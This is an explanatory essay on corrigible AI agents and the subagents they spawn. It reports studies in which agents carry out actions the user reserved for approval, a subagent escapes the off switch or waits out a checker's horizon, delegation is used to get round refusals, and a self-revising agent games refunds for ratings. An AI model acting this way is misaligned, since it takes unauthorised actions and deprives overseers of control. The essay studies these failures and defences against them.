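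This is close to a human-power filter, because the agent in effect removes the actions that violate the safety goals and optimises the task over the rest. Unlike a filter, which may leave no actions, a ranked list always leaves a best one. But the rule is still a penalty. Safety outweighs the task only because the task's reward has an upper limit, and preventing smaller impacts requires larger weights. If c were 0.01, w₄ would have to be more than 200 times w₅.

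In earlier models of the off switch, the agent instead defers because it is unsure what people want, so it can treat their decision to switch it off as evidence that it was about to do something bad. Soares and colleagues doubted that such uncertainty would be enough. They imagined an agent that tries to maximise people's inner satisfaction and is unsure what causes it. The agent would study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and would resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. *The Oversight Game* (2025) describes Nayebi's ranked goals as an alternative that provably meets the corrigibility criteria without requiring the agent to be uncertain about people's preferences.

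### The impact term in Armstrong's world

The low-impact goal is a version of AUP for an agent that can't see the whole world. Each auxiliary goal *u* gives a state of the world a score between 0 and 1. With *k* auxiliary goals, the penalty is

(1/*k*) × Σ | E[*u* without the action] − E[*u* after the action] |,

where E averages over what the agent believes the hidden state might be. Turner and colleagues' AUP asks how well one agent could achieve each auxiliary goal. Nayebi's version asks only how the world scores, so it can register a subagent directly if one of the auxiliary goals is about subagents.

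The 2025 version of *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* compares the world after an action with the world just before it, as if nothing would have changed had the agent not acted. The revised version, published in February 2026, uses the stepwise inaction baseline, in which the agent does nothing while the rest of the world carries on for one step.

The table applies both versions to Armstrong's gridworld, where robot A builds a subagent, SA, that walks past a red button while A does nothing. Nayebi doesn't discuss this case, so the auxiliary goals in the table are invented.

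| Event | What the auxiliary goal scores | Penalty in the 2025 version | Penalty in the 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A switches SA on | Whether a second robot is working | Yes | Yes |
| A switches SA on | Whether any robot is next to the red button | No | No |
| SA reaches the red button while A does nothing | Whether any robot is next to the red button | Yes | No |
| A person presses the red button while A does nothing | Whether anyone has pressed the red button | Yes | No |

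The 2025 version closes Armstrong's loophole if the auxiliary goals cover what SA does. A can foresee the penalty for SA reaching the red button, so it has a reason not to build SA. But A is also penalized for whatever people do on their own, so it has an incentive to make them leave the world as it is. The revised baseline removes that incentive but brings back the loophole, because A matches its own baseline whenever it does nothing.

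In both versions, an auxiliary goal that counts working robots detects SA when A switches it on, but the theorems don't require such a goal. Like the "twenty billion questions" method, the penalty protects only as well as the list of facts it checks.

The revised version suggests two auxiliary goals, one for whether the agent, A, could be off within one step and one for whether A's five goals and their weights are unchanged. Both score the state of the world, but only the parts that concern A. An unstoppable subagent could therefore escape while A's switch and goals stayed the same.

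A would still have to ask for approval to assemble SA, which may be the best protection in the design. But a person who approves each part separately might not realise what A is building. The truthfulness goal doesn't require A to tell them, because a true statement can leave out what matters. Nayebi recognises this problem and relies on the low-impact goal to address it.

### What a copy must do

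Nayebi's game with many rounds includes an action called *spawn*, which starts a new process with its own code, model or prompt. The state of the world then includes a list of every active subagent. Each one must meet the following conditions in all later rounds:

- It shuts down on request.
- It doesn't disable, hide or press the off switch, and it doesn't reduce people's expected control more than doing nothing would.
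- Any subagent that it spawns meets these conditions too.

Nayebi ensures this by defining the spawn action so that every new process inherits the five goals. This avoids the gap in Holtman's design, because a copy that builds engines inherits the same goals as one that builds cars. But the agent builds correctable subagents because its designers give it no other kind of spawn action, whereas Soares and colleagues wanted an agent that prefers to build them.

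The protection therefore depends on recognising every way of making a subagent. Armstrong's robot builds its subagent, SA, from spare parts using ordinary movements, so it never uses a spawn action. The designers could classify the last step of the assembly as spawning, but they would then need a rule that distinguishes SA from a boulder.

### Theorem 3 and its error bound

Nayebi's Theorem 3 covers a game with *T* rounds and an agent that has learned its goals imperfectly. A failure means that, in at least one round, the agent acts without approval, switches itself off, lies or has an impact that the fourth goal penalizes. The theorem states that

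chance of failure ≤ ε × C × (1 + 1/γ + … + 1/γ^(*T* − 1)).

Here ε combines the agent's planning errors with the errors in its learned goals, and C is smaller when the gaps between the weights are larger. Without errors, the chance of failure is zero.

The theorem assumes that the advantage of behaving safely in one round exceeds everything the agent could gain in later rounds from a violation. Otherwise, the agent might act without approval now to raise its scores in many later rounds. If all five scores together can reach at most M in a round, the future gain could be as large as 2Mγ ÷ (1 − γ).

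This condition is very restrictive. Nayebi says that, in the best case, designers can meet it by raising the weights if γ is below 1/3. For higher values, he suggests limiting the rewards. But his formulas appear to require an even lower γ. The first four weights are all at least w₄, so M is more than 4w₄, and the possible future gain is more than 8w₄γ ÷ (1 − γ). The advantage of avoiding an impact is at most w₄, so the condition can hold only if γ is below 1/9. Limiting all rewards equally wouldn't help, because it would shrink the advantage of safe behaviour too.

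With γ below 1/9, an agent values a reward in the next round at less than a ninth of the same reward now. An agent this short-sighted has little reason to build a subagent whose benefits come later, so the theorem is least informative about the agents most likely to build one.

The bound also grows exponentially with the number of rounds because of discounting. With γ = 0.05, the sum in brackets is 1 for one round, 21 for two, 421 for three and about 540 billion for ten. Tětek and colleagues' bound for self-modifying agents grows exponentially for the same reason, and both bounds describe only the worst case.

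The theorem covers only the failures of a single assistant. If the assistant makes 50 copies of itself, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of failure, there is a 39 per cent chance that at least one fails. People would also have to approve the actions of all 50.

The theorem includes a separate result about gradual loss of control, measured on a scale from 0, when people have full control, to 1, when they have none. If the agent doesn't fail, the chance that the loss ever passes a level λ over *T* rounds is at most e^(−λ²/(2*T*)). For a level of 0.9 and ten rounds, the limit is 96 per cent, which is a weak guarantee.

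### Checking an agent that someone has modified

Hackers could overwrite the five goals, so Nayebi also asks whether anyone could check an arbitrary modified agent. He proves that no program can decide, for every agent and environment, whether the agent will ever violate the conditions.

The proof uses the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program will eventually finish. For any program P, we can build an agent that runs P in the background, behaves perfectly while P is running, and disables its off switch if P finishes. A perfect safety checker could determine whether this agent would ever misbehave, and so whether P would ever finish. But no program can determine that for every P, so a perfect safety checker can't exist.

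This result applies to any outside checker that is itself a program, whereas Löb's theorem limits what an agent can prove about successors that reason as it does. The result still allows a checker that sometimes answers "don't know". Nayebi mentions the option of allowing only agents that a checker can handle, but thinks people are unlikely to accept that restriction. Such a restriction seems more feasible for a human-power filter, which only has to limit what its own agent builds.

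The problem becomes manageable if the checker looks only a fixed number of steps ahead. It can then simulate the agent in its environment many times and count the violations. Nayebi shows that the time this takes grows at a manageable rate with the size of the agent and the environment, provided that the number of steps does too. The checker can also add random noise to protect private data. Nayebi thinks the method is practical for tests as long as those safety evaluators use now, which he puts at thousands of tokens (the word fragments that language models process).

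The procedure in his proof is less strict than the definition of safety it is meant to check. An agent counts as safe only if it has no chance of a violation within the fixed number of steps, but the checker passes any agent whose average of violations, after noise is added, is below one quarter. An agent that broke the rules in 10 per cent of runs would normally pass. A designer could lower the threshold, but rare failures take many runs to find. Even without the added noise, a designer would need about 30,000 runs for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a violation that occurs once in 10,000.

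The simulation also has to predict how people and other systems will respond. A subagent that waits to act until just after the last simulated step will pass, as in the example of a filter with a short horizon.

People could repeat the check before each set of steps ran out. If a check of the next 1,000 steps found a violation, they would switch the subagent off before the violation happened. This works only if the subagent still obeys the switch and there is still time to prevent the damage. A check that covers only a limited number of steps must therefore count the loss of the off switch as a violation, even if nothing else goes wrong in those steps.

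## Language-model agents that delegate work and revise themselves

Nayebi's design defines the spawn action so that every new process inherits the same five goals. Current agents lack this guarantee. Most combine a *language model*, a program trained to predict and produce text, with ordinary software that lets the model search files, run commands or send messages. These agents routinely start subagents, and what a subagent inherits depends on that software and on what the parent agent writes to it.

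A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once. This text is called its *context*, and delegating work saves space in it. In *Subagents*, a guide for programmers, Willison describes a subagent as a fresh copy of the agent with a new context, which begins with a prompt (written instructions) from the parent. The subagent does the task and sends back its findings.

His example uses Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. He asked it to change a page that compares two versions of a text, so that the individual changed characters would appear in a darker colour. Claude Code started a subagent to find the relevant code and gave it a prompt listing four things to look for. The prompt didn't mention the darker colour, which the subagent didn't need to know about. If Willison had also told Claude Code to stay out of a certain folder, the subagent would have known only if Claude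 Code had passed the instruction on.

### Prompts, training and software

Suppose a company wants its purchasing agent never to sign a contract that leaves a grower with fewer than four buyers. The company could put this restriction in three places.

| Where the restriction is | What happens when the agent starts a subagent |
|---|---|
| The agent's prompt | The subagent gets it only if the parent or the software copies it into the new prompt |
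| The model's training | The subagent has it if it runs on the same model, but may behave differently in a subordinate role |
| Software that checks every contract | It covers the subagent if the subagent's contracts go through the same check |

Real products mix all three. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, a subagent in Claude Code receives its own prompt and basic facts such as the working folder, but not the main agent's full standing instructions. Most subagents also load a file of project instructions. Two built-in ones, for exploring code and for planning, skip that file to save time and money. They can't write or edit files, which limits the harm, but they would miss any restriction in the file on what to read.

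Software restrictions don't depend on the parent agent mentioning them to its subagents. Built-in subagents in Claude Code inherit the parent's permissions, and subagents in Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, inherit its *sandbox* policy, which limits what the agent can do on the computer. However, OpenAI's *Subagents* explains that a custom subagent's configuration file can override the inherited sandbox setting.

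In Claude Code, the agent can write a subagent's configuration file if the user asks, and the next delegation uses the new version. An agent can therefore build a subagent by saving a short text file, and a human-power filter would have to flag that step for checking.

A subagent may also receive a restriction that it lacks the information to apply. *SARC* (2026), a proposed design for governing agents, gives the example of a rule that depends on the user's risk profile when the subagent has only instructions for calling a tool. It proposes checking the rule as close to the action as possible, at a level that still has the necessary information. A human-power filter would often need this arrangement, because a subagent told to place one order has no information about how many buyers the grower has left.

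No agent in the studies below is reported to run a human-power filter, and losing an instruction in a summary isn't a deliberate attempt to evade one. The studies are still relevant because a filter that relied on prompts or training would have to remain in force through the same handoffs. The closest exception is a bot that Heitzig, co-author of the measure of human power, told to increase human empowerment but not to maximise it. This is an anecdote from the bot's maker, and the instruction makes human power the bot's goal rather than a limit on some other goal.

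### Do subagents keep the user's restrictions?

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MasDrift*, wrote 600 office tasks to test this. In each one, the user asks for some preparatory work but forbids certain actions until they approve them. For example, the agents may have to check pending supplier payments and prepare a batch, but mustn't issue any payment yet, even though they have the tools to do so. Nobody tries to trick the agents, so their only reason to overstep is to finish the job.

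Xu and colleagues gave the tasks to single agents, networks of two to eight equal agents, and hierarchies in which supervisors divide the work and workers use the tools. The table shows averages over five models.

| Arrangement | Tasks with all required work done | Tasks with a reserved action carried out |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 85.1% | 0.4% |
| Network of equals | 86.1% | 0.7% |
| One level of supervisors | 93.9% | 2.7% |
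| Two levels | 98.1% | 11.7% |
| Three levels | 98.6% | 19.8% |

The number of agents doesn't explain the difference, because the largest network had as many workers as the deepest hierarchy but carried out reserved actions in fewer than 1 per cent of tasks. Deeper hierarchies also had more handoffs and more exposure to tools, though, and the experiment can't separate these effects from the effect of depth.

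Xu and colleagues say the restriction weakens or disappears when the task is restated between the user and the workers. They had a language model read the records to find where this happened, and more than 70 per cent of the losses came at the first handoff.

Their own figures suggest this is only part of the explanation. With Qwen3.7 Plus, a model from Alibaba, three-level hierarchies carried out reserved actions in 33.5 per cent of tasks, but the judging model found a lost restriction in only 1.3 per cent. In a comparison with human raters, the judge missed about one loss in six, which is far too few to explain the difference. In most of these tasks, the worker seems to have received the restriction and acted anyway.

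OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had the opposite problem. It lost the restriction in 44.7 per cent of tasks, but carried out reserved actions in only 1.0 per cent when it filled every role. Teams in which Sol led cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano workers carried out reserved actions in 24.9 per cent of tasks, compared with 9.4 per cent when Nano filled every role. Sol's own restraint had apparently made up for its poor handoffs, and Nano lacked that restraint. A company that trained its purchasing agent to protect growers' options could lose the benefit in the same way by giving the routine work to a cheaper model.

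Developers disclosed several incidents in 2026 in which agents acted outside their authorised scope. In one that Xu and colleagues cite, a subagent did so.

Xu and colleagues also compared two defences. One is a separate program outside the team that turns the user's original request into a rule for each tool and checks every tool call against those rules. It reduced reserved actions for every combination of models and lowered the completion rate by only 1.6 percentage points overall. The experimenters automatically approved all its requests for confirmation, so a real user might have stopped more of these actions.

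The other defence passes a list of permissions from agent to agent, and each agent may narrow the list but not widen it. This eliminated reserved actions, but supervisors couldn't foresee which permissions the workers would need and removed too many. In the worst case, the defence blocked 54.5 per cent of the calls the task required, and the completion rate fell by up to 36.3 percentage points. The chain of formal systems had a similar drawback, since each successor's system was weaker than its parent's.

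These results support running a human-power filter as a separate program. Its task would be harder, though, because it would have to predict what people will be able to do after a tool call, while Xu and colleagues' program only has to compare the call with a written request.

### How a requirement turns into a suggestion

*When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines the wording of handoffs between agents. In each of 1,296 runs, a reviewing agent correctly noticed an obstacle, such as a missing security approval for sending a document outside the company. A model then wrote a handoff in a style the experimenters chose, and another agent acted without seeing the full policy. One handoff mentioned the missing approval but called it a formality, and the receiving agent asked to send the document.

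The next agent never chose the forbidden action when the handoff carried the reviewer's finding unchanged, but chose it in 60.8 per cent of runs when the handoff left that agent to sort out the approval. Repeated summarising weakened the restriction more often, in 97.2 per cent of runs, but led to forbidden actions in only 31.9 per cent. The next agent's actions therefore don't always reveal a bad handoff.

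Sun and colleagues then tried two remedies on a set of damaged handoffs, which had led to the forbidden action 85.2 per cent of the time. Restoring the full restriction reduced this to zero. Telling the agent to check for authorisation reduced it to 1.6 per cent but did not repair the handoff, so any later agent that relied on it would need the same instruction.

The experimenters chose the handoff styles and had the acting agent proceed when caveats were the only obstacle. Their figures therefore show how much damage a bad summary can do, but not how often agents write one.

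### Trained refusals in a subordinate role

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. *Delegated Misalignment* (Ying, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models still refuse when they can delegate the request. The study gave 49 harmful requests to each of six models. Each model worked either alone or as a pair of copies, one of which received the request and could delegate it to the other.

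The share of tasks that ended in full compliance rose for four models, including DeepSeek-V3.2, for which it went from 30.6 to 77.6 per cent. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, it fell from 20.4 to 4.1 per cent, and the copy that received the request refused more often than Claude did alone. Delegation can therefore give a model a second chance to refuse as well as a way to avoid refusing.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the delegating copy in each pair was also under pressure to meet a deadline or some other target, so delegation wasn't the only thing that changed. Second, "full compliance" means that the subordinate did everything the delegating copy asked, which may have been a harmless version of the original request. With GPT-5, only 2 per cent of tasks led to a handoff that clearly kept the harmful intent, but the subordinate complied fully in 36.7 per cent. Ying and colleagues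 conclude that the delegating copy often failed to remove all the harm, but some of the instructions the subordinate followed may have been safe.

### Agents that revise themselves

An agent can also lose a restriction by changing itself. The theory of bounded self-modification concerns agents that almost perfectly choose the edits that best serve a fixed goal. Current agents make cruder changes, such as saving notes from past work. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) measured how these changes affect safety.

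In one experiment, a coding agent worked through a set of programming problems for three rounds and saved strategies from its attempts. Its *weights*, the numbers set during training, stayed the same. The agent refused 99.4 per cent of requests for harmful code before the three rounds, but only 54.4 per cent with the saved strategies in its context. Some of the drop may come from filling the context with advice on finishing coding tasks, rather than from anything specific the agent had learned.

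The change can be sudden. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service and tested the agent every ten rounds. Its behaviour was stable through round 50, so a safety test then would have given no warning, but it collapsed at round 60. The logs showed that, after round 50, the agent granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and then began to treat refunds as a way to get high ratings.

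Changes to an agent's *workflow*, the sequence of steps it follows, had a similar effect. An automatic optimiser improved a coding agent by having it make three attempts and combine them. After this seemingly harmless change, the agent refused 5.6 per cent of harmful requests, down from 36.3 per cent. The combining step could favour more detailed answers, which may be more dangerous when the request is harmful.

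Models that updated their weights by training on coding tasks they had written themselves also became less safe, even though the training data contained nothing openly harmful.

Simple remedies made the agents safer but restored neither to its original level. When Shao and colleagues told the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules, its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent. Extra safety training raised one self-trained model's rate of safe responses from 59.5 to 62.75 per cent.

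Memory can make an agent less safe or too cautious, depending on what it stores. Pu and colleagues describe a study by Zhao and colleagues in which a web-browsing agent became more inclined to take unsafe actions after storing experience of harmless tasks. Stored refusals made it safer, but it also turned down more legitimate requests.

Another study in their survey comes closer to an agent editing its own filter, because the system could revise both its skills and the evaluator that graded them. When the evaluator no longer had fixed reference points, one of its measures passed almost everything, while a separate skill score improved. A filter meant to block actions that reduce human power could similarly come to approve every action if it learned alongside the agent, even if no one deleted it.

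The evidence covers fairly short periods. The main studies of repeated improvement that Pu and colleagues compare range in length from two training cycles to 100 search iterations. Runs of this length can't rule out the late collapse that the theory allows. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* recommends also testing whether an agent still responds to corrections after it has edited itself.

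### Models that help to build later models

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged into its own software in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the company's own and counts code rather than decisions about how later models should behave, but it shows that current models are already helping to build their successors.

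A later model's restrictions come from its training and the software around it, and models now write much of a developer's code. If that software included a human-power filter, a model might be helping to maintain the filter meant to restrict it.
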